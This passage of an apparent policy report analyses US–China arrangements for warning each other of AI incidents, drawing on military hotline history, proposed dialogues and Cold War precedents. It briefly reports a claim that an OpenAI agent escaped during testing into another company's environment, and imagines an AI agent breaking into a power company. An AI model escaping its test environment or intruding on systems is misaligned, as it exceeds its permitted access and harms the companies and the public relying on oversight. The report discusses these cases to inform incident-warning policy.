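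Neither man has military authority. They could agree that an AI accident should not lead to a counterattack, but the officers who would plan one take orders from someone else. Neither man runs an organisation that can test a model, although they could bring people who do. The Geneva talks included more of these specialists, at least on paper, and still produced no agreement, which suggests that expertise without rank is not enough either.

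Tying the AI dialogue to trade talks is also a risk. If a tariff dispute broke up the trade talks, the AI dialogue could stop with them, and each side might be tempted to withhold cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on soybeans or chips. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, although neither country gained anything on climate by stopping. The AI dialogue also may not outlast the Trump administration. Bessent is a political appointee, as Chhabra was, and the next president could drop his dialogue as easily as Trump's team dropped Biden's.

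An incident channel needs protection from this more than the dialogue does, because an accident could happen in the middle of a trade war. Bessent and He could keep the negotiations and assign the channel to CISA and CNCERT/CC, whose staff deal with network intrusions every day. Neither agency commands any military forces, but their engineers could at least interpret the logs from an incident.

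## What military crisis lines show about sending warnings

The AI incident channel of September 2026 has no public record yet, but the Chinese and American militaries have tried to warn each other about dangerous events for almost thirty years. During crises in 2001, 2022 and 2023, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and waited between half a day and more than a year for a proper conversation.

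### The talks, the telephone and the rules

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) is the oldest of the arrangements. The two defence ministers signed it in Beijing in January 1998 as the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*. It provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each side, as well as working groups of specialists and special meetings on particular problems. Either government can end it with three months' notice. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a history written for Congress, calls it an agreement "to talk about talking". It has no emergency procedure.

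The Defense Telephone Link connects the Pentagon with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Washington formally proposed it in February 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement four years later. The first operational call, in May 2008, was about American planes bringing relief supplies to earthquake victims in Sichuan. A caller has to give 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. A separate hotline connects the two countries' leaders.

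The rules for encounters at sea and in the air date from November 2014, three months after a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) builds on existing international rules for avoiding collisions. Marine Link reported that a supplement signed in September 2015 covered matters such as radio frequencies for distress calls, and that a separate agreement created formal rules for the military hotline. Captains and pilots can follow the encounter rules without asking their capitals first.

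At the September 2026 summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese list of results published by Xinhua. The list mentions the AI incident channel separately and doesn't connect the two. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the military commitment as an agreement to speed up existing work.

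American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Carras, who runs the China desk in the Department of War's policy office, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the PLA's office for foreign military relations. They discussed adding channels and communicating faster, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In a statement carried by Global Times, China's defence ministry called it the working group's fourth meeting. Neither account mentions AI, and neither government seems to have announced a signed memorandum by early December.

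The MMCA is also active. At its annual session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, participants reviewed how the two forces had applied the 2014 rules over the past year, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

### Three calls for a conversation

| Crisis | Who tried to make contact | What the Chinese side did | Time until a proper conversation |
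|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | Ambassador Joseph Prueher | Did not take his calls; an assistant foreign minister received him that evening | About 12 hours |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Pentagon leaders, reportedly | Did not return the calls and cancelled three sets of military talks | About 16 months for the top uniformed officers |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin | Declined the call | About 14 months for the two defence chiefs |

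#### The 2001 collision

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese navy fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

Prueher, a retired admiral, had commanded US forces in the Pacific. In 1997 he told a Chinese officer that he had wished for the officer's phone number during an earlier crisis over Taiwan. By 2001 he was ambassador in Beijing and knew whom to call, but neither the foreign ministry nor the PLA answered or called back. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I*, he recalls that the ministry wasn't accepting calls from the embassy.

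American diplomats give a more ordinary explanation in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). It was a Sunday, the ministry had no round-the-clock operations centre, and China's leaders were out of town. Both explanations may be right. A duty officer could have answered the telephone, but probably couldn't have said anything useful until the leaders had decided on a position.

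The standoff ended with a letter of 11 April in which Prueher (2001) set out an agreement to meet a week later to discuss the causes of the collision and ways to avoid another. The MMCA allowed for this kind of special meeting, but the one under the MMCA was not held until that September, in Guam, five months after the accident.

#### The 2022 suspension

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August, China cancelled the MMCA meetings, yearly defence policy talks and talks between regional commanders. China never formally suspended the telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh report that it left the link dormant, which made it useless in practice.

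The PLA was firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan that week, so the talks meant to prevent accidents stopped when an accident was more likely than usual.

The two countries' top uniformed officers spoke again in December 2023, when General Charles Brown held a video call with General Liu Zhenli. Neither still holds his post. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025, and the Chinese Communist Party expelled Liu in September 2026. Personal contacts are therefore a weak basis for a warning system.

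#### The 2023 balloon

A Chinese balloon crossed the United States for several days before an American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023. Austin soon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined and later said the American response had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The Wire China concluded that the episode cast doubt on both China's willingness and its ability to respond quickly.

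The 2023 Chinese balloon incident may be the closest precedent for an AI accident. China said the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course, but only after the Pentagon had announced its presence. Most Americans took this for an excuse, and an early warning would have been easier to believe. General Mark Milley, then the top US officer, later said that the balloon had apparently collected no intelligence over the United States and that the wind might have carried it there.

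The diplomats had more success making contact than the militaries did. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke by telephone to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, on 3 February, before the balloon came down.

### Why nobody answered

One reason is that Chinese officials often need approval from their superiors before they speak. In 2001, Jiang Zemin was president and chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). Kan finds that Jiang set the hard line from the beginning and the generals followed him. An officer who picked up the telephone before Jiang had decided risked contradicting him.

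Information also moves slowly between China's military and its diplomats. After the PLA destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in January 2007, the foreign ministry said nothing publicly for 12 days. In 2011, China test-flew a new stealth fighter while Defense Secretary Robert Gates was visiting. Gates asked President Hu Jintao about the flight and thought Hu seemed surprised. A foreign official who calls a Chinese diplomat about a military incident may therefore know more about it than the diplomat does.

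Another reason is that the two militaries have few officers with equivalent jobs. The American side in the MMCA represents a joint command covering all the services in the Pacific. China has mainly sent its navy, although its air force and coast guard also encounter American forces. The defence ministers don't have equivalent jobs either, because China's minister does not command troops. In 2021, Austin reportedly asked to speak to a CMC vice chairman instead, but Beijing offered him the minister.

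Politics explains the longest silences better. American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence near the Chinese coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. A reliable way to prevent accidents makes these patrols safer, so Chinese officials can see it as permission to continue them. Kan reports that at an MMCA meeting in 2010, the PLA refused to accept that an accident was possible and said American operations would be to blame for any further collision. Randy Schriver, a former US diplomat, argued in 2009 that China had more interest in stopping the patrols than in the agreement it had signed.

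Beijing also suspends military talks in protest, for example after American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States has done this too, as when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted military contacts after the 2001 collision. When Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship in March 2009, Gates did not use the year-old telephone link.

Better staffing could probably have shortened the silence in 2001 from half a day to an hour or two. It would have done little in 2022 or 2023, because China refused to talk as a matter of policy.

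### A standing dialogue on AI incidents

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body modelled on the MMCA. They argue that the two governments can keep a dialogue going when it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and offers both sides something useful. Their dialogue would have four functions:

1. It would develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
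2. Officials would routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. The two sides would establish procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. They would consult after an incident and review what had happened.

A coordinating group, led by representatives appointed by each government, would oversee several subgroups that include technical officials, civilian and military cybersecurity specialists, and people from industry. Military channels such as the MMCA and the telephone link would handle AI systems, such as drones, that cause trouble in the physical world.

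The first and third functions would address the biggest gaps in the September agreement. The fourth could save time after an accident, because a standing body would already have a review procedure. After the 2001 accident, the two governments spent ten days negotiating a letter before they agreed to discuss the causes.

The MMCA has lasted almost 29 years and still brings officers together. But the two navies needed eight years of talks to hold their first joint search and rescue exercise under it, in 2006. No working group or annual meeting took place in 2007, and Beijing cancelled its meetings in 2022. The record supports Godek and Elmgren's view that such a dialogue can survive, but not that it will be available in a crisis.

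### Which lessons apply to AI

The most useful lesson is to have someone on duty at all hours who can receive a warning and pass it on without first getting approval. Elmgren and Koh want the channel used regularly for non-emergency exchanges, so that staff know the procedure before they need it. They would keep the channel voluntary and limit it to technical facts, leaving disputes about blame to other channels.

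They would also put it in civilian agencies, because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political shocks. One of their options pairs the State Department and the testing centre CAISI with China's foreign ministry and the CAC. The balloon episode gives this choice some support, since Blinken reached his counterpart and Austin did not. But the foreign ministry was also one of the offices that didn't answer Prueher.

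A written message might work better than a call. A government can refuse a call as a public protest, but it gains very little by leaving a warning unread. Its engineers can also start checking the details before its leaders decide how to reply. The State Department already runs a centre that exchanges written notices about nuclear weapons with other governments.

The dispute over patrols is less relevant to AI, because the United States sends planes towards China on purpose, while neither government wants an AI agent to break into a power company by mistake. Beijing would give up little by answering a warning about such a break-in. Chinese officials could still develop a similar suspicion that the channel lets American laboratories run dangerous tests and then excuse the results.

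The military lines still matter when the AI belongs to an armed force. Lawfare gives the example of an American autonomous system that loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. The US Navy would want to tell the PLA quickly that nobody had ordered its actions. The telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, so it would be useless for this. The 2014 rules would help only partly, because they rely on crews who can talk to each other by radio, and a drone may have no crew. The planned memorandum on crisis communication would be a sensible place for a faster procedure, if the two militaries wanted one.

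#### When the accident begins in a company

After the 2001 collision, both armed forces knew within minutes that something had gone wrong and whose aircraft were involved. An AI incident may start on a company's servers, where only a few engineers can see it. A commentary from Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such a case, as in the imagined break-in at the Jiangsu power company, no American officer or diplomat could warn Beijing until the laboratory had told the government.

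The MMCA offers no guidance on this step. Its delegations consist of officers and officials, who can order a ship's captain to report a collision, but a company's engineers are outside that chain of command. The two proposals partly address this problem. Godek and Elmgren would include industry in the subgroups, and Elmgren and Koh would use CAISI's existing contacts with the American laboratories. But Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped. They would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long.

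That choice is reasonable because the governments can improve both at once. The easiest improvement would be for each government to give its AI laboratories a single phone number to call at any hour and promise not to penalize them merely for reporting an accident early. Without such a report, the officials on duty in Washington and Beijing might first learn of the accident from its victim.

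## Does the way each government is organised limit cooperation?

In a 2026 analysis, Asia Society predicts that the US–China talks will struggle to produce lasting results, partly because neither government has the institutions to implement any agreement.

### The argument step by step

1. Lasting cooperation on frontier AI needs government bodies that combine technical skill, legal authority and access to the top leaders. Skill lets officials judge a model, authority lets them act on the judgment, and access gets them a decision when agencies disagree.
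2. Neither government has such a body. The people who can test models have little power over them, and most of the officials with power can't test them.
3. When the leaders agree on something, nobody can turn it into regular work. Their agreement therefore produces "a channel, not a process".

A channel lets the two sides talk, while a process also requires someone to define the problem, do the work between meetings and check what happened. Asia Society's main example is the Geneva dialogue, which ended after one meeting. It still sees distrust and competition as fundamental, but argues that organisation explains why moments of political will so often achieve little.

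The cases suggest that neither government has a body that both tests AI thoroughly for dangerous abilities and can stop its release. In the United States, CAISI can test a model but has no power to stop its release. China's CAC does little testing for dangerous abilities, although it can stop a chatbot.

It is harder to show that cooperation needs a single agency that combines all the functions. Asia Society criticises the lack of one but recommends several linked channels, which isn't quite consistent. Several agencies could probably do the job if they shared information quickly and someone could settle their disputes. Neither government meets even this easier standard. In June it wasn't clear whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had consulted CAISI, a centre in his own department, before he restricted Fable 5.

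### Who would talk to whom

The table pairs the bodies that would have to work together on five tasks.

| Task | United States | China | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, with the NSA for cyber risks and the NNSA for nuclear ones | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory; CnAISDA represents them abroad | **No Chinese equivalent** with an official mandate to test for severe risks |
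| Stopping a release | Commerce Department, through a disputed use of export law | CAC, for services offered to the public | **No US equivalent** with a clear legal power |
| Setting military limits | Secretary of War and the officials who review autonomous weapons | CMC, under Xi Jinping | Both have authority, but **no known Chinese equivalent** of the weapons reviewers |
| Warning of an incident | No office publicly named; CISA has suitable engineers | No office publicly named; CNCERT/CC has suitable engineers | Possible match, if both governments chose these agencies |
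| Negotiating | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Similar rank, but neither controls the testers or the armed forces |

China has no official tester and the United States has no clear legal power to stop a release, so the organisations best suited to a technical discussion are poorly placed to make promises. CAISI's staff could compare methods with researchers at the Shanghai laboratory, who do similar work, but neither organisation could promise that companies in its country would use the results. The CAC could commit Chinese companies to more, but it has little experience of testing for severe risks.

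CAISI is also an awkward participant because it has published unflattering evaluations of Chinese models. Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers by mid-2026. Asia Society hopes the new dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them real power.

Some agreements do not require the two governments to have officials with matching roles. In the Lima statement, the two leaders only promised to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was already theirs to make. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and a security centre at Tsinghua University. The participants had no authority over either government, but the talks helped produce the clearest understanding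 on AI that the two countries have reached. Unlike that understanding, an exchange on testing would create work for officials.

Two other cases fit the argument less well. Beijing cancelled talks between the two navies in 2022, even though they have expert officers, clear chains of command and a standing agreement to meet. The 2015 cyber agreement faded even though it named the responsible departments on both sides.

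### Chips, distillation and distrust

Distrust explains those two failures better, and AI gives both governments plenty of reasons for it.

A new American rule on chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used such centres abroad to use Nvidia chips they couldn't import. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new curbs among the things that could test the détente.

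Chinese officials have trouble separating these controls from American concern about safety. One American may say that a model is too dangerous to spread, and another that China shouldn't have the chips to train one. Both may be sincere, but following either's advice would leave China behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI in September because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had lent support to that claim in June, when he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). He is also the official who is supposed to negotiate an exchange of testing methods with China.

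American officials are most suspicious of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). The practice is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

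The distillation dispute directly affects safety work. Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a model without access to it, and Asia Society notes that officials in Washington can easily see this as pressure to share American technology. Suppose a Chinese institute wanted to check whether an American model would help someone make a pathogen. It might send the model 200,000 biology questions, including many harmless ones to see whether its safeguards make it refuse too many. The answers would be useful both for a safety report and for training a Chinese model.

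Better organisation would do little about this problem. Even if Beijing created an excellent testing agency, American laboratories would still have good reason to refuse it that kind of access. The two countries could avoid the problem by testing only their own models and comparing methods. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests in EconoTimes limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hold back even these. China would need an official tester for such an exchange, so Asia Society's argument does apply here.

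But distrust doesn't prevent every agreement. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks after the distillation accusations, and their negotiators kept chip controls out of the AI talks. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts still see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Distrust of China also can't explain why Congress hasn't given any American agency clear power over releases.

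### What the leaders want

Bessent said in November that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If he is right, the limits of cooperation may depend mostly on what the two leaders care about.

China and the United States can agree on specific joint tasks when they care about an issue, as they have on trade. In 2026 they created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Through the Board of Trade, they agreed to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for better tariff treatment, and they set up a working group on barriers to farm trade. The AI dialogue has no comparable list of tasks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's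 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi talks about AI safety more often, but his government also gives priority to development.

Asia Society could fairly answer that trade supports its argument too. Both countries have had trade ministries for decades, with officials who know the tariff schedules and have authority to bargain over them, so when the leaders wanted a trade deal, these officials could write one.

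So far, the delay in naming offices for the incident channel looks more like low priority than bad organisation. Each leader could choose an existing office to receive warnings without creating a new agency, but by early December neither government had publicly named one. If both had named offices and the warnings had then got lost between ministries, bad organisation would be the obvious cause. However, ten weeks isn't long, and the governments may have settled the matter privately.

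### Which forum should govern AI

China and the United States also disagree about where countries should negotiate over AI. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel. He also called the dialogue with Washington "an important pathway" for developing AI for good, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

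China has meanwhile set up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which cites the Chinese business magazine Caixin, also lists Brazil, Ethiopia and Venezuela.

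WAICO is outside the UN system, which is slightly awkward for Beijing because it wants the UN to lead. Beijing can point out that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. But Guterres also said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI, which applies to a US–China dialogue as well as to groups of Western countries.

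Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the organisation's proposed design with 14 other international bodies and agreements on AI. They scored how strongly each emphasised several principles, from 0 to 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0, the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2.0, the lowest possible score. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established organisation had opened membership to all countries without a test of political values while also putting development first. WAICO looks slightly less unusual on their own scores, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all countries and scored +1.0. They wrote before WAICO was founded, so its score reflects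 China's plans for the organisation rather than what it has done.

A development agenda appeals to countries with few chips and engineers. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. The agenda fits American concerns about severe risks less well, because governments that join for the training may not want to spend meetings discussing models that escape human control.

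At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI, on the same day that Xi asked him to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Some American analysts worry about China's influence as well as regulatory burdens. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argues that a country that sets the standards for AI can also strengthen its technological lead.

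The dispute didn't stop the two governments from setting up their dialogue, but it would matter much more if they developed a common safety test. China would probably want to take the test to the UN or WAICO so that other countries could adopt it, and the Trump administration would probably see that as the start of global regulation.

### What happened in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, but they still set up working arrangements.

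Miller (2020) explains in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed the American and Soviet governments how badly they communicated. According to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his telegrams to a runner and hope that he would go straight to the Western Union office. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August.

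Later agreements needed staffed offices as well as a telegraph line. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to warn the other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They had no dedicated offices for such notices until April 1988, when risk reduction centres opened in Washington and Moscow under an agreement signed in September 1987. The centres' staff exchanged written notices in standard formats, for example about missile launches.

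The clearest example is the treaty of December 1987 that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let each side inspect the other's missile bases, which no American agency had ever done on Soviet territory. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency the following month, and inspections began in July 1988.

These cases show that two governments can reach an important agreement before suitable bodies exist, and that no single body needs to have skill, authority and access all at once. An officer at a risk reduction centre couldn't stop a launch or advise the president, but he passed the message to people who could. Asia Society is still right on the more modest point that each government needs somebody to do any work an agreement creates.

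The 1987 treaty also made it fairly obvious whom to hire, because it specified the missiles, the sites and the kinds of inspection. The September 2026 agreement on AI incidents doesn't define an incident. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche points out that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. More precise wording might therefore help cooperation more than reorganising ministries would, and it could come first.

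The Cold War comparison has limits. The US and Soviet governments owned their missiles and employed the people who understood them, so the Pentagon could staff the inspection agency largely from the armed forces. Private companies now employ many of the leading experts on frontier AI models. Missiles are also much easier to count than an AI system's abilities are to measure.

Political leadership mattered in the Cold War too, because offices and crisis lines help little when a leader has decided not to talk. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of missile talks in protest at new American missiles in Europe, although both sides had experienced negotiators. Talks resumed in 1985, and the treaty followed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. War on the Rocks argues that American and Soviet crisis lines helped to prevent escalation, but that Beijing rarely uses the ones it has agreed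 to.

### What the remedies would require at home

Asia Society expects a layered arrangement rather than a single treaty. It would take at least one or two years to build and would include technical talks between evaluators, political oversight and a few narrow measures on risks that both sides recognise. A separate military track would cover subjects that Bessent and He Lifeng can't settle.

| Remedy | What Washington would have to do | What Beijing would have to do |
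|---|---|---|
| Technical track on testing | Let CAISI meet Chinese evaluators, fund the work and decide which methods to keep secret | Give one institute an official mandate and a direct link to the CAC |
| Political track | Put the dialogue in an office that outlasts one administration | Choose a lead who can bring in the CAC and the ministries |
| Military track | Have the Department of War take part regularly | Send an officer who can speak for the CMC |
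| Standing dialogue on incidents | Get laboratories to report accidents and staff an office at all hours | The same, including for models not yet offered to the public |
| One agency with all the powers | Pass an act of Congress | Take powers from several ministries |

The technical track looks like the easiest of these to set up, because CAISI and the Chinese institutes already exist. Its success may depend heavily on which subject comes first. Asia Society proposes starting with cybersecurity and biosecurity, but warns that Chinese hacking and distillation make cyber questions especially sensitive. It suggests that misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may be easier to discuss, since neither government wants such knowledge to reach other countries or terrorists. Biology is probably the better subject to start with, because evaluators could discuss how to measure whether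 a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon without giving each other access to their models or revealing how to break into a network.

The incident dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose would require companies to admit mistakes early. Washington could begin with voluntary promises from companies, while Beijing would have to extend its rules to laboratories that the filing system doesn't cover. The two governments could make these changes without trusting each other, and the changes would be useful at home even if the dialogue failed.

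The Americans would find it harder to sustain a political track. The State Department's bureau for arms control and deterrence has career staff and a rough counterpart in the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. But Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would suit the release of commercial models, with so much money at stake. Moving the talks to the bureau would also take them away from Bessent, who can get a decision from Trump. In China, officials often stay in office longer, but the foreign and commerce ministries can't give orders to the CAC or the army, so Xi would have to make sure the right agencies cooperated.

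Military talks would need Chinese officers with enough authority to discuss limits on AI, and the purges have left few. The United States would have to decide whether to offer anything in return, such as a public rule on AI in early warning systems. The two militaries could still discuss accidents involving drones, because their working group on crisis communication already meets and its officers know the existing rules for ships and aircraft.

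A single powerful agency on each side would come closest to Asia Society's ideal, but it would also be the slowest remedy. Congress would have to settle its long argument about regulating AI, and Chinese ministries would have to give up powers they are still competing for. The American and Soviet governments managed nuclear weapons without such an agency, dividing the work among negotiators, inspectors and message centres, each with a fairly limited job.
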